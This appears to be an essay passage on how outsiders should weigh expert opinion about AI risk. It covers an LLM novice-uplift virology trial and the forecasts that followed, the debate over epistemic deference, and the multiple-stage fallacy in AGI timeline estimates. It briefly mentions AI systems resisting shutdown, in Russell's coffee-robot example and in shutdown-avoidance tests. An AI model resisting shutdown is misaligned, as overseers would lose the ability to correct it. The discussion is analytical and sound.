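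Even on a written test, people using an LLM don't get the full benefit of what it can do. Hindustan Times reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the virology test they took. Beginners with LLMs scored 28%, while the latest LLMs scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The beginners' figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which concludes that LLMs can bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond on such tasks. The beginners still scored only about half as much as the best LLMs. Part of the gap may be due to newer models, and part to people asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer.

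In the laboratory, beginners also had to notice when an LLM was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner may lose a week on a mistake that an expert might have spotted. The virology test can't measure this problem, because it scores the model's answers without testing whether a beginner can tell which ones are wrong.

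Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques. Over the weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Some people with LLMs may not have learned to use them well. About 40% never uploaded a picture to an LLM, but people who used LLMs more heavily did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

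The last link, from laboratory skill to an epidemic, also depends on things the trial didn't measure. The participants worked legally, with equipment and materials provided. Someone planning an attack would have to get these without being caught, and would have to want to kill many people. But an attacker might also have years of training, several helpers and much more than eight weeks. One of the trial's organisers stresses in a commentary published by METR (2026) that the trial covered only one kind of threat, a beginner working alone. AI could still help a team of experts considerably.

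The commentary also explains why companies once relied on written tests. As long as LLMs did worse than biologists, their low scores were a reason to think they couldn't be very dangerous, because a model can't give good advice without knowledge. That reason no longer applied once o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because giving good advice takes more than knowledge.

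Sceptics can make a similar mistake by treating a risk that hasn't been shown as one that has been ruled out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review from a few months before o3's result, concluded that popular fears were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". That conclusion applied to the studies and models of the time. O3's test score doesn't refute it, since the review was about whether AI increases the risk of harm, and the trial gives it some support. But neither the review nor the trial shows that a later model would be harmless.

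### Why the risk estimates barely moved

Parry and colleagues had also asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

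That looks like a small change for people who had overestimated the success rate with LLMs by a factor of five. But an outbreak counted as human-caused even if it began with a laboratory accident, and beginners with chatbots are only one possible source. Suppose that a forecaster's 0.3% consisted of 0.2% from accidents, governments and trained scientists, and 0.1% from beginners using AI. If the trial persuaded the forecaster to halve the second part, the total would fall only to 0.25%. (This split is invented.)

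The small change also fits the forecasters' answers about other possible results. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with LLMs, it was 1.3%. They evidently thought the trial was relevant to the risk, but that even a tenfold increase in beginners' success, from 5% to 50%, would only multiply the risk by about four.

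It is harder to explain why the starting figure was still 0.3%. By then o3 had passed the virology test, and the experts in the earlier study had said that a model passing it would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later survey included many superforecasters and some respondents may have counted on safeguards. The later survey also used a slightly wider definition of an outbreak, but that should have pushed the estimate up. The most likely explanation seems to be that people who had thought of the test as a distant milestone took it less seriously once a model had passed it and nothing terrible had happened. They may have been right to do so, but in that case the 1.5% was a poor guide to what they would believe after a model passed.

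Forecasters also disagreed much less in the follow-up. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues see the narrower range as a sign that the result helped to build consensus. But the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, and people can move towards the middle of a group without learning anything about epidemics.

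If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, that will be very weak evidence about whose estimate was best, because that outcome is only about 1.01 times as likely under the 0.3% estimate as under the 1.5% estimate.

### What a newer trial might find

The trial was too small to settle how much the LLMs of 2025 helped. Its planners had expected far more successes. With so few, the trial would have failed to detect an effect nearly two times out of three even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success. It is also out of date, because four new leading models came out while it was running and the strongest models of 2026 are much better at most measured tasks.

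*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, suggests that this could matter a good deal. One of the core tasks began with choices that people could make entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 participants with LLMs had chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to complete the task, which made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

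Many of the wrong choices followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They work for SecureBio and the think tank RAND. SecureBio created the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that a model's knowledge matters. The researchers can't tell whether participants who chose wrongly would have failed at the practical stage anyway. Their finding still weakens the popular explanation that AI can't help because laboratory skill comes only from practice. Better advice would remove part of the obstacle, though nobody has yet shown this by giving the newer models to beginners.

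The forecasters don't expect much change. After learning the result, they predicted that 7% of beginners with LLMs would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These low forecasts may be an overreaction to one surprising result, especially as the forecasters made them before the reanalysis. A repeat of the same size would be a poor test of this, since it would have to distinguish between about five successes and about eight.

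## Should an outsider judge the argument or follow the experts?

Someone who hears that most experts doubt a claim about AI can either adopt the experts' opinion or judge their reasons independently. The better choice depends on how well the person can judge those reasons and on how much the experts know that they haven't said.

### When an argument makes authority irrelevant

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist, Barry, and a delinquent fourteen-year-old, Charles, who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else should believe Barry much more readily. Both then give full technical arguments, which turn out to be equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the details, Barry's fame is now almost no reason to favour his claim.

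Yudkowsky explains this by how experts come to hold their opinions. If a claim is true, there will usually be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments will usually accept it:

truth → argument → expert opinion.

An expert's opinion is therefore evidence that a good argument exists. Someone who has already assessed the argument, A, in full learns nothing more from the opinion, so

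P(truth | A, opinion) = P(truth | A).

In probability theory, the argument is said to "screen off" the opinion. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, but someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not it is night.

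The equation holds only if the outsider can assess the argument fully, and if the experts' opinions depend on the truth only through that argument. To see how much the first condition matters, suppose that a strong argument exists for 80% of true claims of some kind and 20% of false ones. Experts accept a claim 90% of the time when there is a strong argument for it and 10% of the time when there isn't. The table shows the probability of a claim that started at 20%. (All the figures are invented.)

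| What the outsider knows about the argument | If experts accept the claim | If experts reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 8% |
| It is certainly strong | 50% | 50% |
| It is certainly not strong | 6% | 6% |
| It seems strong, but the outsider often misjudges | 45% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the outsider recognises 70% of strong arguments but also mistakes 40% of the others for strong ones. The experts' opinion then matters nearly as much as it does to someone who has never seen the argument. If the experts had rejected the claim, an outsider who ignored them and gave it a 50% chance of being true because the argument seemed strong would be badly overconfident.

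The second condition fails when experts know something they haven't put into the argument. The nurses in Kahneman and Klein's paper could detect infections from signs they couldn't at first describe. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, because good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence and because judging a step in an argument can take intuitions that come only from decades of work. He would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes.

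Sometimes even the experts don't have the counterarguments yet. In a "fast take-off", AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s, because the published arguments had significant gaps. Others later published reasons to expect slower change, and several readers became much more sympathetic to that view. Someone who checked every step of the original case in 2005 might have found no mistake and still missed the best objections.

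Surveys such as the AAAI's present a more basic problem, because respondents often don't give an argument. An outsider who reads a critic's essay and finds it weak can set aside that critic's authority, but not the authority of hundreds of respondents who may have had other reasons for their views.

In *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported two experiments on how people combine an argument's content with the reliability of its source. They found that the two had a multiplicative effect on how convincing people found the argument, as Bayes' rule predicts, so a reliable source helps a strong argument more than a weak one.

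To see why it should, suppose someone reports a test result that occurs 90% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An unreliable person would report the same result half the time, whether or not the claim was true. If the listener is 90% sure that the speaker is reliable, the report has a likelihood ratio of about 6. If the listener is only 20% sure, the ratio is about 1.4. For a weaker result, which occurs 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, the same drop in trust lowers the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.1. The experiments suggest that people roughly understand that trust matters more when the evidence is stronger, but they don't show that people can tell a strong technical argument from a weak one.

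### The case for deference

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should usually give their own opinion no extra weight just because it is theirs. If two equally able people have studied the same question and disagree, neither can settle it by pointing out which opinion is their own. An outsider who disagrees with most specialists has even less reason to favour their own opinion, because the specialists are probably better judges of the question.

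Lewis separates what someone believes "by my lights" from what they believe all things considered. A researcher might think the evidence she has seen makes a claim 80% likely, but settle on 60% after allowing for colleagues who disagree. Lewis thinks the 80% is usually the more helpful figure to publish, because it lets readers combine her evidence with other people's. Suppose three experts have each examined different evidence, and each finds that it favours a claim by 3 to 1. Together, their evidence favours the claim by 27 to 1. But if the second expert also counts the first's evidence, and the third counts the evidence of all three, they will report 3, 9 and 27 to 1. A reader who treats these as separate evidence will multiply them and get 729 to 1.

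Lewis's distinction also answers the complaint that modest people would never try anything new. Szilard could have worked on a chain reaction while accepting that Rutherford was probably right. A field may even do better if some researchers spend years on ideas they would bet against.

The other well-known defence of deference, Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), draws on personal experience. Alexander describes a friend in business who couldn't find employees with "the basic skill of believing arguments", which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even if it was unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander sided with the people who lacked this skill. He had been convinced by several unorthodox accounts of ancient history, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He decided that his feeling of being convinced was useless on this subject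 and that he should believe the historians.

We can express his experience as a likelihood ratio. If a reader finds 90% of sound books on a subject convincing and 85% of unsound ones, the ratio is only 1.06. If they first thought a theory 5% likely, being convinced by a book should raise that to about 5.3%, however overwhelming the case felt. The same reader might have a much higher ratio in a subject where they can check the steps, such as arithmetic.

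Alexander's test is easy to apply to AI. An outsider who finds an essay convincing can read a good reply before deciding. If the reply is just as convincing, and so is the answer to it, the outsider probably can't judge this argument and should give the experts more weight. The drawback is that someone who never acts on surprising arguments will also ignore the good ones. In January 1939, most people would have been right to distrust their own judgement of nuclear physics, but physicists had to take the argument for a chain reaction seriously.

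Many philosophers hold that it isn't rational to rank one's own way of thinking below other people's, because doing so involves an odd kind of self-distrust. Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, answers that such modesty is permissible in some groups whose members have limited abilities and work together, such as juries. One reason is the jury theorem, which shows that when fairly reliable jurors judge independently, each is more likely to be right if she adopts the majority's verdict than if she keeps her own.

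### The case against deference

Yudkowsky attacks modesty of this kind in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He advises outsiders to ask whether the experts work in a system that would reward somebody for finding and correcting the supposed mistake. Anyone who notices that a large company's shares are too cheap can make money by buying them, so an amateur who thinks he has noticed this is probably wrong. But a central bank's officials may lose nothing by making a mistake, and outsiders who see it can't profit by correcting it.

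His main example is the Bank of Japan. He concluded from reading economics blogs that its policy was far too tight and was costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank later changed course, and he writes that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3% in real terms.

The figures don't support the story very well. Japan's economy had already grown in 2012, before the change, and it hardly grew in 2014, when the government raised the sales tax. Even if growth had risen sharply, one country's results over a year or two couldn't show that the policy caused it. Some of the bloggers were also professional economists, so this isn't clearly a case of an amateur beating the experts. Yudkowsky had chosen between two groups of experts, which is the choice Goldman's novice faces.

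His question about rewards is still worth asking about AI. If scaling up current systems stopped producing better ones, companies that noticed early could save billions of dollars, so they have good reason to look for signs of it. Nobody earns much by correctly estimating the risk of human extinction, and if it happened, nobody who had predicted it would be alive to be rewarded. Experts therefore have a much stronger incentive to reach an accurate consensus on next year's test scores than on extinction, whether their view of extinction is alarmed or relaxed.

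However, an outsider can nearly always think of a reason why experts might have bad incentives. A review in The Philosopher describes Nathan Ballantyne's warning that our own bias may lead us to see other people as biased. Someone who finds bad incentives only among experts who disagree with them should doubt their own judgment. Their criticism would be more convincing if they identified the bad incentives before finding out what the experts think.

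Yudkowsky has also objected to the argument that people shouldn't trust their own confidence, since cranks are confident too. He argues that people who are awake can know they are awake, even though people who are dreaming often don't know it. This is logically fair, but in practice an outsider needs some sign of not being a crank, and confidence can't be that sign. A record of correct predictions could be, as could finding an error that the experts then acknowledge.

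People who reject expert opinion often end up following someone else. A reader who distrusts the AI researchers in a survey and believes Yudkowsky or LeCun because of his reputation is still deferring, but to one person instead of many experts. That could be sensible if the person had an outstanding record on similar questions.

Modesty may also undermine itself. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]* asks what a modest person should do if experts on knowledge think that some people shouldn't always be modest. Following those experts would mean accepting exceptions to deference, which is a real difficulty for anyone who wants a rule without them. It makes little difference to someone deciding whether to believe physicists about cold fusion, because philosophers who disagree about the general rule could still agree on that case.

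### How a detailed argument can mislead

Outsiders who judge an argument themselves may trust it more if it is long and precise. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give such an argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and split its arrival by 2043 into ten steps.

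| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AGI costs less than $25 to do what a person does in an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself don't delay it that long | 90% |
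| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The rule for combining the steps is a basic law of probability. For four steps,

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C).

Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Small changes in these probabilities can greatly change the result. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 60% give 0.6%, which is nearly 60 times lower, and a reader may have no idea which of the two figures a particular step deserves.

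Critics call the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry, gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures for the other two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has won four unlikely victories is probably stronger than anyone thought, and it is hard to allow for this fully when estimating the later stages in advance.

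The entry describes two further errors. People treat a stage as necessary even when there is a way around it. For example, Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage. People also prefer middling probabilities because 95% sounds overconfident, so anyone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this objection. They say their probabilities are conditional, and that they would have given the growth in chip production far less than 46% if they hadn't assumed progress in the earlier steps. They also point out that the same method gives 41% for transformative AGI by 2100. Ten steps produce that figure if their probabilities average about 91%, so the method doesn't force every answer towards zero.

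Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a deeper criticism in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. He thinks that many of the steps aren't separate requirements, because success in one can make up for failure in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. As an analogy, he adds up five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below average. The total has an even chance of being above average, but someone who thought that all five numbers had to be above average would put the chance at 1 in 32.

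Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer weren't assuming that a war, for example, would make AGI impossible. Their 70% was the chance that no war would delay it past 2043. Christiano answered that this made war one of many influences on the date, and that it would make as much sense to list events that could bring the date forward. Another commenter added three such events, including an international race to build AGI and an economic boom that paid for more research. Giving each event a 5% chance raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and giving each a 1% chance raised it to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that it was very reasonable to include such events.

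The critics are right that the list leaves out ways of succeeding, so 0.4% is probably too low. But they haven't shown that transformative AGI by 2043 is likely. Nearly all of the 14% comes from three figures that the commenter chose for illustration. The original case also includes evidence about robots that doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities, so the criticism of the list doesn't affect it. Sanders argues that present-day robots aren't good enough for most human jobs, whatever controls them, because many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour and hardly any company hires them to. Christiano thinks this evidence matters less than it seems to, because AI that automated research could make better robots arrive much sooner.

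People who quote the estimate as a reason not to worry about AI have also misunderstood it. Sanders wrote that he and Allyn-Feuer expected AI to become "wildly more powerful" in the coming decades, that they considered AI safety important, and that they would have given a higher probability for a less demanding definition. They doubted that a system that could cheaply do both physical and office work would arrive by a particular date.

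Yudkowsky goes further than the other critics and recommends never multiplying stages, since even Silver couldn't do it reliably. Jeff Kaufman, who once used the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, thinks this is premature. He notes in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that Yudkowsky had only two examples, the forecast about Trump and Kaufman's own estimate, and that nobody yet knows whether Kaufman's estimate was wrong. Businesses often use the method to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and Kaufman says it does better than guessing the total directly. But businesses have good data for every stage, which nobody has for the stages on the way to AGI.

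The opposite mistake makes an event look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how this can happen when someone lists many alternative ways for a thing to occur. Suppose a writer names ten independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a modest-sounding 10%. The chance of at least one is then

1 − 0.9¹⁰,

or 65%. If each really deserved 2%, the answer would be 18%. If all ten depended on the same unlikely event, such as a company losing control of a very capable system, the total could be hardly more than the chance of that event. Readers should therefore be as wary of a long list of dangers as of a long list of obstacles.

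### Four tests of a mechanism argument

An outsider who can't follow every step of a mechanism argument can still ask four questions about it:

- Does it name the quantity that limits the result?
- Does it explain why other routes are closed?
- Does it state what would prove it wrong?
- Is it consistent with things that people have already observed?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name a limiting quantity, the cost of the computing that AGI would need to replace an hour of human work, so anyone who disagrees can say which figure in the calculation is wrong. Sanders said that lowering the estimate of the computing needed by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the probability of that step from 16% to something like 26% or 36%. The total probability would still be below 1%. Critics can't recalculate the claim that AI "lacks true understanding", because someone who says this hasn't said how much understanding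 a task requires or how to measure it.

The question about other routes matters most when the argument is that something can't happen. The conservation of energy rules out every route to perpetual motion, but Rutherford's calculation ruled out only one route to atomic energy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that proving a technology won't arrive means ruling out every route to it. Showing that something could happen takes only one workable route. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot is enough to show that a machine could resist shutdown without wanting to live. To show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, he would also have to explain why developers couldn't train the machine to accept being switched off, and why nobody would stop it.

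An argument should also give people a way to find out that it is wrong, ideally before the final outcome. If companies were selling AI that did nearly any job for less than $25 an hour in 2035, eight years before the forecast's deadline, the 16% would look far too low. LeCun's argument about compounding errors fails this test because he named no minimum error rate. Arguments about extinction are harder to test, because nobody could learn from the final outcome. But people who make them can still predict smaller things, such as how often models will try to avoid shutdown in tests, and change their minds if those predictions turn out to be wrong.

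Checking an argument against what people have already observed is the easiest of the four for outsiders, since they can often do it without understanding the argument. If the proof by van Rooij and colleagues were right, learning to label photographs would be intractable, but computers had been doing it for years. Newcomb could have made a similar check by looking at birds. An albatross's wingspan is about 30 times that of a small hummingbird, so the scaling rule he relied on evidently didn't prevent large birds from flying.

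Christiano applies this kind of check to the estimate of computing costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on the human brain, allowing about a million computer operations each time a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Christiano argues that, by that standard, matching the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet computers already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Sanders replied that they didn't think AI had to copy the brain neuron by neuron, and that it was already far better than people at some tasks. If so, the brain is a poor guide to how much computing the remaining tasks will need, unless Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can explain why those tasks are different.

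An argument can pass all four tests and still be wrong, for example because of a mistake in the data. If it fails one, its conclusion may still be true, since people often give bad arguments for true claims, but the argument should do little to change anyone's mind.

### Combining a survey with an argument

Bayes' rule allows an outsider to use both the experts' opinion and a check of their reasons. Suppose the claim is that scaling up current approaches will yield AGI, and an outsider starts by giving it a 40% chance. A survey like the AAAI's then finds that most researchers doubt it. If surveys of this kind find such doubt about 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones, the likelihood ratio is one third, and the probability falls to 18%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

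The outsider next finds out the respondents' main reason and checks it. The reason may prove strong, weak or untestable. Each finding has its own likelihood ratio, which compares how often a check would produce that finding when a doubted claim is true with how often it would when the claim is false.

| Finding about the main reason | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
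|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Weak | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Untestable | 30% | 35% | 0.86 |

The full calculation is

new odds = old odds × survey ratio × ratio for the finding.

If the reason is strong, the two ratios multiply to about 0.08, and the probability falls to 5%. If it is weak, they multiply to 0.8, and the probability rises to 35%. That is slightly below the original 40% because some respondents may have had better reasons they didn't give. If nobody can test the reason, the probability is 16%, almost the same as before the check, and the outsider has to rely on the experts' general reliability.

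The next table repeats the calculation with different inputs. In the bottom row, the respondents doubt nearly everything, so their doubt has a ratio of 0.8 instead of one third.

| Starting probability | Survey ratio | After the survey | Reason strong | Reason weak | Reason untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 4% | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 40% | 1/3 | 18% | 5% | 35% | 16% |
| 70% | 1/3 | 44% | 16% | 65% | 40% |
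| 40% | 0.8 | 35% | 12% | 56% | 31% |

Two people could accept the same survey, agree that the doubters' main reason was weak, and still end up at 8% and 65% because they started at 10% and 70%. Neither would have miscalculated, so they would need to argue about the starting figure, which usually means arguing about which past cases to compare AI with. In the bottom row, the claim ends up at 56% when the reason is weak, which is higher than it was before the outsider had heard from any experts. This can happen when habitual doubters have looked hard for an objection and the best one they found doesn't work.

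It isn't clear which column applies to the real AAAI survey, because the respondents didn't say why they thought scaling was unlikely to succeed. Some may have thought that LLMs can't carry out long, exact procedures, a reason that later experiments have weakened a good deal. Others may have thought that neural networks will never reliably apply rules to cases unlike those they learned from. That is harder to test, because people disagree about how unlike the cases have to be. An outsider who knew only the first reason would give the claim a much higher probability than one who knew only the second.

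The outsider may also be a poor judge of the reason. Suppose that half of their checks amount to picking one of the three findings at random. A finding that the reason is weak then has a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2.4, and in the main example it raises the probability from 18% to 26% instead of 35%. If all of their checks were random, the probability would stay at 18%, and they would do just as well to follow the experts without reading the argument.
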